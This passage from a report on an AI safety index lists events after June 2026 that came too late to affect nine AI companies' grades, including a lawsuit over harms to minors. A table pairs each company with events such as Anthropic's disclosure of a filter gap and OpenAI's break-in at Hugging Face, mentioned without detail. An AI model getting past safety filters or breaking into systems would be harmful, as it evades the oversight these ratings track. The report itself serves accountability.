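### Events since June 2026

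By December all nine companies had replaced the models that the reviewers assessed, which included Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and xAI's Grok 4.1. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes new models from OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Meta in July, the month the Index came out. In October, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT harms minors, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). The table lists some other events that came too late to affect the grades.

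| Company | After 3 June 2026 | Domains most affected |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Disclosure of the filter gap; evaluators inside the company; delay to training | Risk assessment, safety frameworks |
| OpenAI | Break-in at Hugging Face; delay to Astra; dismissal of three safety researchers | Current harms, safety frameworks, governance |
| Google DeepMind | New leadership; plan to move the responsibility team; long safety report on Gemini 4 Argon | Governance, risk assessment |
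| Meta | Open-weight Muse models | Risk assessment, current harms |
| Z.ai | Delay to the weights of GLM-5.3 for safety work | Risk assessment |
| Alibaba | Removal of attack data from Qwen4-Max's training | Current harms |
| xAI | Framework without numerical limits; tests of AI research ability | Safety frameworks, risk assessment |
| DeepSeek | Open-weight V4.1-Flash | Risk assessment, current harms |
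| Mistral | Open-weight Large 4; the safety classifier Shieldstral | Risk assessment, current harms |

Some of these events, such as OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face and its delay to Astra, would probably have opposite effects on a company's grades.

The institute publishes the Index twice a year. The previous winter edition came out in December 2025, and in early December 2026 the July edition was still the latest.
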